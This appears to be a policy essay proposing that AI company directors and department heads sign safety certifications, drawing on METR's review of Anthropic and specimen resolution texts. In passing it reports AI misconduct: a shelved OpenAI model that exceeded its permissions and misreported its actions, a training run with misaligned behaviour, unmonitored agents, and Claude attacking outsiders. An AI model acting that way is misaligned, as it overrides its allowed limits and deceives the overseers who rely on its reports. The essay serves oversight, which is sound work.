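According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic began giving six METR staff company computers, office space, and nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessment team in October, and has no veto over their risk analysis. Amodei had proposed that every frontier developer do something similar, and compared it to government supervisors sometimes working inside banks.

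The comparison with bank supervision makes the AI arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the company socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

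Gyges is right about authority, but the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to assess. METR sharply criticized Anthropic's evidence in May and October, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do, but it agreed both times that the risk was low. An AI regulator should be able to reject or replace an evaluator, as OIG can with an independent review organization. The evaluator's access should come from law or from a contract that the company can't cancel when it dislikes a draft.

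The check should also be compulsory. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

### When to sign

A yearly certification suits a medical practice whose billing changes slowly, but an AI company can release several major models in a year. Some of the risk also begins before release, when the company's own staff start using a model. Department heads should therefore certify before a major model's first wide use inside the company and again before its release. The directors could adopt a resolution every six months, to match the period that Anthropic's August report covered.

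Signing before a release also lets the company find problems while it can still act on them. The drawback is time pressure. If an evaluator gets only ten business days, everyone involved will know that a late discovery could make the company miss its launch date. A company could also avoid certifying by calling a new model a minor update, so the requirement to certify should depend on what the model can do, not on its name.

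OpenAI has shown that a company can hold back a model without any personal certification. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had expected to use it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month. Safety head Saachi Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its permissions and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

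OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is evidence against the view that companies will release anything unless someone faces punishment. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

A certification would have added little here, because the safety staff's concerns prevailed. It would matter more at a company where those concerns had been overruled. There, the head of evaluation would have certified that the new model was worse on two tests, and the executive who released it anyway would have had to explain why. The public hears about models like Astra because companies choose to announce their decisions. If another company has released a model with similar results and not disclosed them, nobody outside it would know.

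A signer who learns that a certification is wrong should also have to correct it within days, without waiting for the next one. Calvin criticizes Anthropic for telling Congress in writing that incidents in which Claude attacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration," a position it later walked back. Amodei agreed that the company could have better handled this and some other matters on Calvin's list.

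### What happens when a certification is false

A regulator of AI companies would have no threat like exclusion, because AI companies don't depend on any customer as much as a hospital depends on Medicare. The government could stop buying from a developer, but most developers could survive that, and the government might need the model more than the developer needs the contract.

The closest substitute is to let a regulator hold back any major release until it receives a complete certification. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 billion a year, a 30-day delay would cost about $400 million, or 400 times California's maximum fine for a single false statement. Giving a regulator this power would require a new law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a similar one in September 2025. Their bill would bar companies from releasing advanced AI systems unless they took part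 in a federal evaluation program, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

Such a power is contentious because a government could misuse it against a company it disliked. Calvin, by contrast, criticized Anthropic because a draft federal bill it had shared with Congress seemed to him to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block an AI system. An automatic hold for a missing signature leaves officials less discretion than a power to decide that a model is too dangerous. But it would not stop a company that signs falsely, so the regulator would need other penalties for that.

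Proposals to punish executives personally differ mainly in what the government would have to prove. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Corporate Executive Accountability Act, a 2019 bill that was not specific to AI, would have allowed up to a year in prison for executives of very large companies who negligently let them break certain laws. A law like this would give an executive who could gain billions from a release something to lose. But negligence means falling below a standard of care, and if Cotra is right, AI safety has no agreed standard yet. Juries would have to set the standard themselves after a disaster, when almost any decision can look careless.

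Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is narrower. The regulator can require a company to name a senior manager, who commits a crime by failing to take all reasonable steps to stop the company from giving the regulator false information. A court can apply this rule without deciding how safe a website ought to be.

An AI law should follow the narrower approach. Signers would be liable for falsely claiming to have done checks or for leaving out problems they knew about, but not for a sincere forecast that turned out wrong. This would address the valid part of the startup investors' objection to SB 1047.

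Fines would do little to deter a founder whose shares are worth billions, and a company can usually reimburse anyone else who is fined. A temporary ban from the signer's job is harder to pass on to the company. The regulator should also investigate whoever decided to release the model first, so that safety staff aren't the easiest people to punish.

### Two specimen texts

A board resolution on these principles could be quite short:

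> Each of us has read the company's full safety report for [period] and the outside evaluator's review of it. We questioned the evaluator and the heads of training, security, evaluation and deployment, with no other executive in the room. We attach a list of everything else we relied on.
>
> As far as this inquiry shows, the company did everything that its safety framework of [date] required, apart from the failures listed below.
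>
> We judge the risk of a catastrophe from these models to be [level], mainly because [reason]. The evidence [is / is not] strong enough to rule out a higher level.
>
> Failures, disagreements and loosened rules: [list or "none"]

In the third paragraph, directors state the level of risk and the strength of the evidence separately, because a board can be fairly confident that nothing is wrong but have poor evidence. Directors who choose "is not" should also have to describe what evidence would settle the question and when the company will collect it. Otherwise boards could choose "is not" every time, and the answer would soon be uninformative.

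A department head would sign something more factual:

> I have run [department] since [date]. I had the authority, staff and computing power to do the job, except as noted below.
>
> I carried out every check on the attached list on the date shown. As far as those checks show, the department ran every test and control that the safety framework assigns to it, except as noted below.
>
> I asked my staff in writing what this certification leaves out. I attach their answers unedited, including those I disagree with.
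>
> Exceptions: [what happened, when we learned of it, who is fixing it, by when, and whether the model stays in use]

The first paragraph gives department heads some bargaining power. A head of evaluation who asked for more computing power and didn't get it can write that down, and the chief executive will expect it.

### METR's review as a test

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence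 suggested.

Suppose Anthropic's directors had waited for this review and then had to sign.

| Wording | Could they honestly have signed it? |
|---|---|
| "To the best of our knowledge, the company has an effective safety program" | Probably, without mentioning any of METR's criticisms |
| "We judge the risk to be low" | Yes, because METR's best guess was the same |
| "The evidence is strong enough to rule out a higher level" | Only if they had good reasons to reject METR's view, and they would have to record the disagreement |
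| "Our models are not dangerously misaligned" | No, because nobody had enough evidence to state this as a fact |

The first statement is close to OIG's resolution, and it is the least informative. With the specimen text, most honest boards would have written something like this:

> We judge the risk of a catastrophe from these models to be low, mainly because they are not yet capable enough to cause one, but the evidence is not strong enough to rule out a higher risk. The evaluator doubts that our methods would detect a higher risk, and thinks our monitoring is weaker than our public report suggests.

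The directors could reasonably have disagreed with METR. Its reviewers had seen only the internal report, and Anthropic may have had better evidence that the report left out. In that case, the resolution would have had to identify that evidence, which would have given outsiders more information than they have now.

Stating the reason for the level matters as much as stating the level, because a board that relies on limited capabilities has to reconsider each time they improve. It might not have to if it relies on good safeguards. Anthropic's November determination about AI-accelerated progress came less than three months after its August report, so the directors would have had to correct a six-month resolution early.

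A certification that the company had crossed no threshold would have been harder still. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In August, the directors could honestly have certified that the company judged its models had not crossed the threshold. But by METR's calculation, Anthropic's figures put it only just below the threshold. A director who knew how close the figures were should have listed them under disagreements, even if everyone at the company agreed that the models had not crossed it.

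The department certification would have required more specific exceptions. The head of deployment would have had to list the classifier gap and the unmonitored agents, and the head of training would have had to list the run that included misaligned behavior. Anthropic disclosed these problems anyway, so the certification would have added who was responsible, when that person found out and what they had signed six months earlier. If the head of deployment had certified in February that the classifiers covered every product, the evaluator could have asked to see the test requests.
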